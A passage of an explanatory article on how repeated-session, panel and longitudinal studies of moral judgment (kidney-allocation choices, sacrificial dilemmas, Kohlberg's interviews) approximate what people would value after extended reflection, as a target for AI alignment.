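# Multi-session and longitudinal studies as approximations of extended moral reflection

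## Why one sitting may not show what a person would value after long reflection

Extended reflection is moral thinking spread over weeks, months or years, with chances to learn, argue and revise. People reflect this way on whether to have children, whether to eat meat and what they owe their parents. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, propose aiming powerful AI at what are usually called idealized values, instead of at what people say they value now. Idealized values are what a person or group would value after reflecting under much better conditions, such as with more time, knowledge and consistency.

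Nobody can directly observe what a person would value after long reflection. Most research on moral opinion records people's views in a single session, usually lasting less than an hour. A smaller body of work tries to approximate longer reflection by returning to the same people, keeping them talking for months, or seeking out people who have been reflecting for years.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

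The best-known proposal of this kind comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what goal the builders of a superintelligent AI should give it. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, though in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. A helper who knew where the diamond was and still gave him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

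The full proposal covers all of humanity and accounts for far more than one missing fact. An AI would work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and look for where those wishes agree. Knowing more covers the case of Fred's boxes. Thinking faster covers what a person would see with extra time. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might prefer a much simpler one after another week's thought. The third condition covers desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but he actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror, so the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Growing up together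 matters because people change their minds in company, and a forecast of what each person would conclude alone would miss most of that.

People's extrapolated wishes may be a better target for AI than an opinion poll because current opinions can contain factual errors, like Fred's, and moral errors. Yudkowsky points to segregated buses, which many people alive in 2004 could remember, and to slavery, which once seemed normal and harmless, and asks which of today's practices will later look just as wrong. An AI tied to the majority opinion of a given year would preserve that year's mistakes. He also doesn't trust the programmers to write down the correct principles, because they have no special moral standing and a short list would omit whatever they forgot. Extrapolation instead bases the answer on what humanity would want. If people would on reflection reject the whole scheme, the system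 should, at least on paper, replace itself with something they do want or shut down.

Anyone can claim to know what you would want if you were wiser. Yudkowsky accepts this objection for dealings between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and a politician who claims to serve Fred's deeper will over his protests should not be believed. For the AI, Yudkowsky proposes a rough measure called distance. At short distance, a person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, but the conclusion would then seem obvious. At long distance, the person's present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Greater distance weakens the case for steering people towards the result more than it weakens the case for heeding a warning from their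 extrapolated selves. Yudkowsky calls these notions ad hoc and allows that a person's reflection might not have a single end point.

Even if the notion of distance is ad hoc, it is the most useful part of the essay for studying real people. An interviewer can test a short-distance claim in an afternoon by explaining the supposed conclusion and asking whether the person agrees. A medium-distance claim is harder to test because the person would agree, if at all, only after the education and argument, and someone who has had neither cannot yet report that agreement. No study of living humans extends to long-distance claims.

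### What a quarter of an hour yields

A well-designed single session can still reveal a good deal. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a method called Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. The third is about which weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants then said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

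GPT-4, a language model, ran the interviews and was instructed to get past slogans. When someone wrote that abortion is murder, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, ask for a story from their own life, or ask whom they admired and what that person would pay attention to. For 97% of participants, the interview produced a "values card", a short list of things the participant attends to when choosing and regards as part of living well.

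In the second stage, participants judged which values are wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, for a person in a certain context, if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might, for instance, clarify what really mattered in the second or balance it against other concerns. Participants read three stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one card to another, and after each story they said whether the character had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the arrows led back to where they started.

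Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had landed in a fair place, even after seeing a neighbouring card that others had voted wiser. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. On the abortion question, the value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion rose towards the top as votes accumulated, although nobody had named these women as experts beforehand.

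The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced a much richer record than a poll would. Klingefjord and colleagues refuse to average people's values because values improve over a life, and they describe the graph as a map of that learning. They also contrast their method with coherent extrapolated volition, which they read as treating humans as black boxes whose wishes an AI must simulate. They argue that it is better to take an explicit snapshot of what people care about and train on that.

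But an arrow in the graph records only that a participant read a short story about somebody else's change of heart and found it a change for the better. She has not lived by the new value, run into its awkward cases, or been tempted back to the old one. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is agreement at short distance. The researchers also prompted GPT-4 to make every transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a vote may reflect the merit of the value or the skill of the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. A fifteen-minute session cannot show whether the same participant would produce the same card a month later, or whether she would still call the other one wiser after arguing about it with her sister.

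### Whether people would accept the outcome

Researchers can also use a single session to ask people whether they would accept the results of reflection, without having them reflect. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports a survey of about 1,000 workers in the United States. Respondents rated whether each of seven ways of settling moral disagreements would lead to good social policy: democracy, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, maximizing consent, the agreement of friends and family, debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking about the issue for a very long time. They then rated the same seven in an imagined future society whose members are well-meaning and far smarter and better educated than anyone today. Finally, they were asked to imagine that a method used in that society had reached a conclusion they disagreed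 with, first in general and then on abortion.

On average, respondents approved of nearly all the ways of deciding. Approval was higher when the subject was a good future society, lower when the outcome contradicted the respondent's own view, and lower still when the subject was abortion. Even on abortion, only the agreement of friends and family was rated below neutral. This is encouraging for a proposal like Yudkowsky's because it suggests that people who will never agree about abortion might agree on how to decide about it.

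More than 80% of the same respondents thought it unlikely that they would change their mind on a moral belief within the next ten years. On average, they also expected each of the seven procedures to converge on the view they already held. Those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, though the correlations were all below 0.5. This expectation therefore probably explains some of the support, but not all of it.

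In a follow-up survey in October 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe first checked whether the wording had produced the result. Reversing the order of the answer options made little difference, and neither did asking about the procedure's quality instead of agreement with it. They then tried to lower agreement and succeeded. Respondents approved less when the people deciding held moral or political views different from their own, when they were reminded that people have flaws, and when they were told the procedure would reach the opposite of their view on abortion. Approval fell much lower when benevolent AIs replaced the benevolent future humans in an otherwise almost identical description. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people do not judge a procedure separately from its outcome and from whoever runs it.

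A third survey, reported in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target: Attitudes on "near-term" AI* (Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn, 2023), asked another 1,000 people what instructions a powerful AI of the next decade should follow. According to *Aligned with who?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the most popular instruction was to consider many possible outcomes and take the action with the best result for society. Asking a wide range of people what they prefer roughly tied for second with doing what the AI's users would do if they had a very long time to think. Respondents ranked both above following the users' current values, and ranked following the wishes of the company that made the AI last. It is unclear how this fits with the earlier distrust of AI decision-makers. The summary suggests that the earlier question may have put people off by describing a world in which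 AIs make all the decisions, or that the difference is noise.

The three surveys are useful evidence about whether the public would tolerate an AI aimed at idealized values, but not about what those values are. No respondent had thought for a very long time about any of the questions, or had to live with an unwelcome conclusion they had reached themselves.

### Three histories behind one changed answer

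Going back to the same people later seems the natural remedy, but their answers may differ between sessions, and a difference can mean several things.

Suppose Ana tells an interviewer in January that eating meat is morally acceptable. In June the interviewer asks again in the same words, and she says it is wrong.

Perhaps she spent the spring thinking about the question. She read about how farmers raise and slaughter pigs, noticed that her reasons for refusing to eat dogs also applied to pigs, and looked for a difference that would justify eating pigs. Her brother, who hunts, gave her his best objections. She accepted some of them, and now thinks hunting deer is less bad than buying bacon. In June she can explain what changed her mind, and she still finds it convincing. This is reflective change, meaning a change of view made for reasons the person has considered and still accepts.

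Or perhaps in March Ana moved into a flat with three vegans. Nobody lectured her, but she became slightly embarrassed about eating meat, and by June she readily called it wrong. If she had moved in with three meat-eaters, she would have given the same answer as in January. This is outside influence, a change of view caused by a conversation partner, a group, the wording of a question or events, however good the reasons are. Her flatmates may have excellent arguments, but Ana's change would still be outside influence if it was caused by their company rather than their arguments.

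In the third history, Ana's view did not change. She has no settled opinion about meat and little interest in forming one. In January she answered "acceptable" after a good lunch, in June she was tired and said "wrong", and in July she might say "acceptable" again. This kind of variation is noise: it comes from inattention, mood, guessing or indifference, not from a change of view. Answers to moral questions vary enough between sittings that researchers cannot assume noise is absent.

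The interviewer's file contains the same two entries in all three histories. Only the first history looks like a step towards what Ana would value after extended reflection, and even that is uncertain, because a person can weigh reasons honestly and still go wrong, for instance by relying on a false report about pigs. An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret. Ana might say "acceptable" in both months because she had tested the view and kept it, or because she had not thought about it since January.

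The histories can also combine. A flatmate may start Ana thinking, and she may then work the matter through for herself. The more her new view depends on reasons she has weighed, and the less on the flatmate's presence, the more the change counts as reflection rather than outside influence. Yudkowsky's own proposal would have people grow up together, so contact with others cannot count as contamination in itself. An investigator needs some way to tell what the new view depends on, perhaps a record of Ana's reasons from the months in between, another interview after she has moved out, or answers from similar people who never met the flatmates. Asking her twice in one quiet week would give some idea of how much her answers vary when nothing has happened.

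Several kinds of study supply some of what a single sitting lacks. The simplest gives people the same moral choices again after days or weeks. Panel studies follow a fixed sample of people for years and question them in repeated rounds, called waves. Diaries and month-long conversations show how people describe their values as ordinary life goes on. Deliberative groups meet over months to work through a question together. In chain designs, each session starts from the conclusions of the one before. In some experiments, people discuss a moral question with an AI system, and researchers check their views two weeks later. Studies comparing moral philosophers with other people treat professional training as a stand-in for long reflection. A few studies examine the views and conduct of people who have spent years reflecting on how to live.

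## The same moral choices put to people again over days and weeks

Three research projects gave people the same life-and-death choices more than once over an uneventful week or two to measure how much their answers varied. One used dilemmas that philosophers debate, and the other two asked who should receive a scarce kidney.

### Six dilemmas in three waves

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, part of a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Rehren (2020) put six sacrificial dilemmas to an online sample three times, with six to eight days between waves. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people only by sacrificing another. In one of the six, poisonous gas is leaking into a room in a chemical plant, and the five workers inside cannot get out in time. A visitor can push a switch that diverts the gas into a smaller room, where it will kill one worker.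 Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" at the midpoint. Rehren changed the characters' names between waves so that fewer participants would recognise the stories.

Rehren recruited 461 people, most of them British, and analysed the answers of 241. The others had dropped out, returned too late or failed an attention check, a story that resembled the rest but ended with an instruction to pick a particular answer. Between the first and second waves, 48% of ratings moved by at least one point, and 14% crossed the midpoint, which he calls a reversal. In the gas dilemma, a reversal meant saying one week that the visitor should push the switch and the next week that she shouldn't, or the other way round. This dilemma had the highest reversal rate, 20%, and the lowest, 6%, was for a case in which a surgeon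 could kill a healthy patient to supply five others with organs. Between the second and third waves, the overall reversal rate was 12%.

These rates are close to those found over a much longer gap. Rehren calculated reversals in an existing panel whose members had rated general moral statements two and a half years apart, and found a rate of 13% to 20%, depending on the area of morality. The people and the questions were different, so the comparison is loose. But if most changed answers came from people gradually revising their views, two and a half years should produce far more of them than a week.

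In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a short account of the published study, Rehren considers three possible explanations for the changes and finds no support for any of them. One is that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually hard, but answers to ordinary moral questionnaires, repeated about a month apart, were not clearly more stable. Their correlations between waves ranged from 0.46 to 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the dilemmas between the first two waves (1 would mean that first answers perfectly predict second ones). Another explanation is that people felt more certain the second time. That would push ratings towards the ends of the scale, but it couldn't explain why anyone crossed the middle.

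The remaining explanation is that participants had thought about the dilemmas between waves, or talked them over with someone, and changed their minds for reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for this kind of reflective change in several ways. If it had occurred, the new answers should mostly have lasted into the third wave, but they tended to move back. A one-point shift in one interval between waves went with an average shift of about 0.39 points in the opposite direction in the other.

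That figure would be about 0.5 if each rating were a fixed view plus a new random error, because an unusually high second rating makes both the rise before it and the fall after it look large. It would be zero if every shift were permanent and unrelated to the next. The actual figure is much closer to the first case, though some lasting change is still possible.

The other tests also found little evidence of reflection. People who scored high on open-minded thinking, enjoyment of mental effort or resistance to tempting wrong answers were not consistently more likely to change their ratings. Some participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking or talking about it, but Rehren reports that they accounted for only a small proportion of the changes. This evidence is not conclusive, because someone who thought hard in the first week could still reconsider in the second,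 and general open-mindedness is a poor predictor of whether someone thought about a particular dilemma that week. Still, the three tests have different weaknesses, and all of them count against reflection as the main cause.

### Who should get the kidney

Kidney allocation is a real problem, unlike the trolley and gas leak dilemmas, and some researchers have proposed building the public's moral views into software that helps to solve it. To learn those views, researchers usually show people pairs of patients and ask which should receive the only available kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people would choose the same patient on another day.

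The researchers ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, and asked everyone to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. In the second study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the number of elderly relatives who depended on them, their time on the waiting list, their expected working hours and their weight. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. To make the repeats hard to spot, the researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of the features.

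Their measure is response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match his or her most frequent answer:

response stability = times the person chose the more frequent answer ÷ times the question appeared

Someone who sees a pair of patients ten times and picks the same one eight times has a response stability of 80%. With two options, the score cannot fall below 50%. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, uses the same formula, but a sentence next to it mistakenly describes the score as the share of answers that differ from the most frequent one. That share is the instability, which is 20% in this example.

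Three of the six repeated pairs in Boerstler's second study were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two dependents, while the second would gain 5 years and had none. Participants chose the first patient 99% of the time, and average response stability on the easy pairs was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On the three hard pairs it was between 85.8% and 87.9%. In one hard pair, one patient would gain 10 years, had a dependent and had waited longer, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and could work twice as many hours. The sample split 53% to 47% on this pair. Across the hard pairs, some people always chose the same patient, while others were no more consistent than chance. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis chose the same patient every time on all six pairs.

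Careless clicking doesn't explain the changed answers well. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They weren't rushing either, since on the pair just described they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The number of differences between the patients also didn't explain much, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five features and still had a response stability of 99%.

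Boerstler and colleagues used all of each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The gap between the two patients' scores was the best predictor of response stability. On the hard pairs, people wavered more when the scores were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern in a bigger sample and with eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. Average instability in their study ranged from about 6% to 20% and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs.

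Keswani and colleagues conclude from such associations that the instability is more than random noise, because it depends on how hard people find the choice and how they go about making it. That is true if "random" means unrelated to anything, but small, passing influences should matter most in close calls. A bad night's sleep will not change a participant's answer if she thinks Patient A has a much stronger claim, but it might if she thinks the claims are almost equal. Her answers would then be less stable for difficult pairs even though her view of kidney allocation stayed the same.

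She might also be indifferent. Neither study let her declare a tie, so someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims has to pick one and may well pick the other next time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that her underlying approach could still be consistent. They add that the patients are not indifferent, so software that imitates her should register the tie instead of learning whichever answer she gave.

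Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, relies on people's ratings of possible answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish raters who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it from raters who form a preference on the spot, based on whatever seems important at that moment. Raters in the second group may think of a different consideration next time, but their answers still reveal something about what they care about. A participant who gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain on one day, and to the patient who has waited longer on another, may care about both. This is a reason for research on idealized values to keep inconsistent answers, since they may come from conflicts that a person would need more time to work out.

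A larger sample does not necessarily remove the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency in two datasets of ratings leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Whether people changed how they decided

A repeated pair shows that an answer changed, but not whether the person has started to care about different things. To look for that, both kidney teams fitted a statistical rule to each participant's 60 choices in a session. The rule predicts which patient that person would choose from any pair. They then fitted a separate rule to another session and checked how often the two rules chose the same patient. Keswani and colleagues call the result model stability when they have corrected it for agreement that would arise by chance:

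model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two rules agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Boerstler and colleagues used the uncorrected percentage. In their second study, rules fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Some disagreement was expected, because 60 choices are too few to determine a rule exactly. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, and the rules fitted to their sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. The real participants' agreement was 9 percentage points lower, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that participants changed how they decided from one session to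 the next.

The simulated choosers never wavered on close calls, but real people do. A person with fixed priorities who wavered on hard pairs would also produce session rules that agreed less than 88.6% of the time, so simulating such a person would be a fairer test. Rules fitted to two different participants agreed on 73.4% of pairs, which makes people seem hardly more consistent with themselves than with strangers. But the researchers fitted those rules to all of each person's sessions. This gave the rules less error than rules fitted to a single session, so the comparison understates how consistent people were.

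Keswani and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that participants were changing. Model stability was lower when the gap between two sessions was longer, whereas noise of a constant size should have the same effect after two days as after eight. The correlation was only −0.12, so the effect is slight. To find out who was changing, they split 404 participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability.

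The 196 people with steadier answers tended to simplify their rules, relying more and more on the feature that already mattered most to them. For example, a participant might begin by weighing dependents, drinking, waiting time and years of life gained, and by the last session decide almost entirely by years of life gained. After a few hundred pairs, she may have worked out what she really cares about, or she may be tired and have found a quick way through the task. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and say that the choices alone cannot show which is right.

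Another result slightly favours the shortcut. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, and the people with steadier answers reported being influenced by more features than their fitted rules seemed to use. Someone who had decided that drinking was irrelevant would presumably say so. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

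The people with less steady answers kept using many features. For 55 of them, the fitted rules stayed fairly constant while the answers wavered, as we would expect if their views were settled but their answers were noisy. For the other 153, the rules changed as well. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants treated each pair as a fresh problem or answered partly at random. The 153 also answered faster than the 55. The measured change in their rules' weights grew with every session, but the measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise. Errors in fitting the rules would also raise it.

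### Predicting later choices

Instability in a person's moral preferences limits how well a system trained on one week's answers can predict the next week's. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on individual participants and also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers. With one of the individual networks, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and rules were both unstable than for people whose answers and rules were both stable. The gap was 5 points with GPT-2, but GPT-2 was less accurate than the individual networks for every group.

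A real change in a person's priorities should make an old model steadily less accurate, while noise should make the person as hard to predict tomorrow as next week. For the least stable group, errors did grow with the number of choices since training, and the growth was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. But for models trained on the first session, doubling the number of choices since training added less than one percentage point of error, while the gap between this group and the most stable one was about 10 points from the start. Most of the difficulty therefore looks like noise, and even the growth in errors could come from people getting tired and answering more erratically.

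### How many changed answers to expect from noise

Response stability of 86% sounds high, but it implies a lot of changed answers. Suppose that everyone facing a hard kidney pair has a favoured patient and picks that patient 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers differ if the person picks the favourite first and the other patient second, or the reverse:

0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24

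An interviewer who asked twice would see 24% of participants switch patients, though nobody had changed their view.

In reality some people are much steadier than others. In Boerstler's second study, response stability on the hard pairs had a standard deviation of about 14 points. This lowers the expected number of switches, because perfectly steady people never switch and even a coin-tosser switches only half the time. If *m* is the average stability and *s* its standard deviation, the expected share of changed answers is:

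2 × [*m*(1 − *m*) − *s*²] = 2 × (0.1204 − 0.0196) = 0.20

So about 20% of participants would switch answers without changing their view. The true figure is probably a little higher, because response stability overstates the consistency of people who waver. Someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would score about 62% on average, not 50%, because whichever side came up more often counts as the favourite.

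This share is a noise floor, the amount of apparent change researchers should expect when no one's view has changed. It depends heavily on the question. For the easy pairs, where answers are 99% stable, it is only 2%, so researchers cannot measure it on easy questions and apply it to hard ones.

A high floor also makes real change harder to detect. In the earlier simple case, where everyone is 86% stable, if a tenth of the participants come to prefer the other patient between sessions and then favour that patient 86% of the time, the share of changed answers rises only from 24% to 29%. Roughly three quarters of the people whose answers changed still hold their original view, and about a quarter of those who did change their minds give the same answer both times. Two answers per person might show that a group's views have shifted, but they don't reliably identify the individuals who reflected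 and changed their minds.

More repeats would help, especially within a session. Boerstler's second study and Keswani's study both showed each repeated pair twice per sitting, but their measure of response stability combines those answers with answers from other days. If people contradict themselves as often within twenty minutes as across a week, the week has probably added little. A comparison group can serve a similar purpose, as in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), where talking with a neutral control chatbot did not change moral ratings.

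### Who stayed to the end

Asking people to come back costs participants, and the losses in these studies were large.

| Study | Sessions requested | Started | Completed all sessions | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren | 3 | 461 | 262 (57%) | 241 |
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 10 | 30 | 17 (57%) | 19 |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 10 | 82 | 29 (35%) | 52 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 1,410 | 132 (9%) | 404 |

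The kidney studies analysed more people than finished because they included those with partial records. Boerstler's study required at least half the requested answers, and Keswani's required at least three valid sessions. Failed attention checks account for some of the losses. In Keswani's study, 1,227 people were left after the researchers removed those who failed, so most of the remaining losses were people who didn't complete enough sessions.

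People who stay for hundreds of kidney decisions are probably more patient and attentive than those who leave. If so, the noise floor for the general public is higher than these studies suggest. But people may also leave because they find the choices upsetting or take them too seriously to rush, in which case the noise floor could be lower than the studies suggest. Keswani's design allows a partial check, because even people who left after one session had answered each repeated pair twice. Researchers could compare those answers with the first-session answers of the people who stayed.

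### What happened between the sessions

Between sessions, the researchers gave participants no arguments or new facts about kidneys and did not ask them to discuss the patients with a friend. In Keswani's study, sessions were 45 hours apart on average, and even participants who completed all five finished in a little over eight days. The short gaps and the lack of intervention between sessions make repetition a good measure of noise, but they also mean the studies cannot show how much people would change after learning more, hearing objections or living with the consequences of a choice.

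The researchers also tried to stop people from recognising the repeats, so participants had little chance to notice that they had contradicted themselves and decide which answer they preferred. *PRISM-X* (2026) instead showed 530 people what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted an AI to behave, and asked whether it still represented their preferences. They could then edit the text until it did. A person who sees her old answer may stick to it just to appear consistent, so this is a worse way to measure noise. But if she rejects it, she has at least compared it with what she thinks now. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked eight people in a two-week pilot to judge a chatbot's help again at later decision points, when they might have seen how its advice turned out.

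## The same people followed for years

A person has far more chances to reflect in ten years than in the week or two that the kidney studies lasted. She also grows older, and may finish school and live through several elections. Researchers who follow people for years can see which changes last, but they have more trouble finding out what caused them.

### Twenty years of interviews about Heinz

The most famous study of this kind began in Chicago in the mid-1950s as the doctoral research of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The archive record of his data, *Longitudinal Study of Moral Development, 1955-1977*, lists 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from two suburbs, half middle class and half working class. The first wave also included 12 delinquent boys, and 12 other participants joined later. Interviewers returned every three or four years until 1977, when the oldest of the original boys were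 in their late thirties. Only 60 of the 96 participants gave more than one interview, so the study can't show how moral reasoning changed in the other 36.

The interview consisted of nine dilemmas. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985), a textbook chapter, describes the best-known one. Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist paid $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only about half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should have done that and why, then whether he violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him.

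Kohlberg was interested in the reasons, not in the yes or no. He sorted them into six stages:

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical comment on Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair deals | He can steal it if he wants her to live, but he needn't if he would rather marry someone else |
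| 3 | Being a good person with good motives | He is a good man who wants to save someone he loves |
| 4 | Keeping society in order | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos |
| 5 | Basic rights and democratic procedures | Her right to live matters more than property, so the judge should punish him lightly |
| 6 | Principles that everyone could accept from any position | Even the druggist would put life first if he didn't know whose place he would occupy |

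A ten-year-old at Stage 1 and an adult at Stage 4 may both object to stealing because it is against the law. The adult can explain what laws do for a society, while the child can only add that thieves go to jail.

Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the main analysis in 1983. Participants generally moved up the stages in order, and their scores fell between consecutive interviews only a few percent of the time. A textbook graph of their data, Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then falling, and Stage 4 becoming steadily more common into young adulthood. Stage 5 also increased with age but remained rare. Kohlberg and other researchers found nobody who consistently reasoned at Stage 6. Kohlberg eventually stopped scoring it, partly because he had decided his dilemmas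 could not distinguish it from Stage 5.

This pattern looks very different from the wavering answers about kidneys. If stage scores were only noise around a fixed level, they would fall about as often as they rose. But falls were rare partly because of the scoring. Under an earlier version, some participants seemed to slip back during college. Kohlberg then revised his definitions of the stages, and the 1983 analysis used a revised scoring manual. The earlier version may well have been too crude, but the study is a weaker test of the sequence because the same participants' apparent regressions helped shape the revision.

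Kohlberg believed that people moved up through the stages by thinking, rather than through biological growth or direct teaching by parents and teachers. When they met objections that their present outlook couldn't handle, they looked for an outlook that could. Crain imagines a man who thinks everyone should obey the law because society depends on it. When a woman points out that Nazi Germany was well organised too, he begins to ask what makes a society good as well as orderly. That would be reflective change, but Kohlberg's interviewers saw each participant once every few years and did not observe such conversations.

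Kohlberg's stages mostly describe how someone argues, so even a perfect record of people moving through them would reveal little about what those people would finally value. People at Stage 3 or Stage 4 can conclude either that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. Kohlberg expected people to agree at the highest stage. He thought that if Heinz, his wife and the druggist each reasoned impartially from the others' positions, they would all conclude that the wife must be saved. This is a prediction about idealized values, but it concerns a stage that he could not find in his participants.

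### Whether a higher stage is a better one

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, published the best-known objection in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys and men, and she argued that they undervalued a way of thinking she heard more often from women. Someone who asks who will get hurt, and how Heinz and the druggist might still come to an understanding, sounds like Stage 3, while someone who asks whose rights take priority sounds like Stage 5. Gilligan saw concern for care and relationships as a different moral outlook that can itself mature, rather than an earlier step towards thinking about rights.

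Other critics made a similar complaint about culture. Kohlberg took his idea of justice from the philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, but many thoughtful people have found duty to God or to one's community more convincing. The objection is especially serious for research on idealized values, because a psychologist who defines moral progress as movement towards individual rights will conclude that people who progress care more about individual rights. A monk who reflects for thirty years and becomes more devoted to obedience may get a low score, however well he has thought it through.

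Kohlberg's side replied that the order is not arbitrary, because each stage can handle problems that the previous one can't. For instance, Stage 4 reasoning has trouble explaining what is wrong with a stable tyranny. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) tested whether other people see the same order. They asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of the different stages by moral sophistication. The students' rankings matched the predicted sequence.

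This is good evidence that the order isn't just Kohlberg's taste. It is weaker evidence that the higher stages are better, because a student can find an argument about rights more sophisticated than "he loves her" and still think love is the better reason to act. Also, all the participants were in schools or universities, which reward abstract argument.

For the *Israeli Moral Development Study, 1969-1978*, John Snarey, Joseph Reimer and Kohlberg interviewed 92 young people of both sexes from cities and kibbutzim up to three times. In their 1985 report on the kibbutz participants, they again found mostly upward movement and no significant difference between the sexes. They also found that the scoring manual missed some of the participants' mature communal reasoning, partly conceding the critics' point. The sequence seems reliable up to about Stage 4. Above that, the scores depend heavily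 on which moral philosophy the scorer finds most convincing.

### Two ways to explain a changed answer

Survey researchers can avoid this dispute by recording answers to a fixed question without deciding which answer is wiser. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 it included three panels, and the people in each were questioned three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey analysed 183 questions and scales on subjects including abortion, sex, race, religion and government spending.

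They compared two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer. Under active updating, she starts from her previous answer and adjusts it for whatever has happened since:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

Her new answer then becomes the starting point for the next one, so changes tend to last. Under settled dispositions, she has a personal baseline from before the study began, and passing influences push her away from it only for the moment:

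answer now = personal baseline + passing influences

Suppose a survey asks Ruth how strongly she agrees that a working mother can have just as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). She chooses 2 in 2008 and 4 in 2010.

Perhaps Ruth went back to work after having a baby in 2009, and the experience changed her mind. If she is an active updater, her latest answer best predicts her next one, and we should predict a 4 in 2012. Her 2008 answer doesn't improve the prediction, because she no longer holds that view.

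Or perhaps Ruth has mildly agreed with the statement since she was a teenager. In 2008 she had just read a gloomy article about nurseries, and in 2010 she had just had lunch with a cheerful colleague who has three children. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good clues to her baseline, so we should predict their average, (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.

Ruth's actual answer in 2012 cannot settle the matter, since a person with a baseline of 3 will sometimes say 4. Kiley and Vaisey therefore combined the two accounts in one equation and fitted it to everyone who had answered a given question three times:

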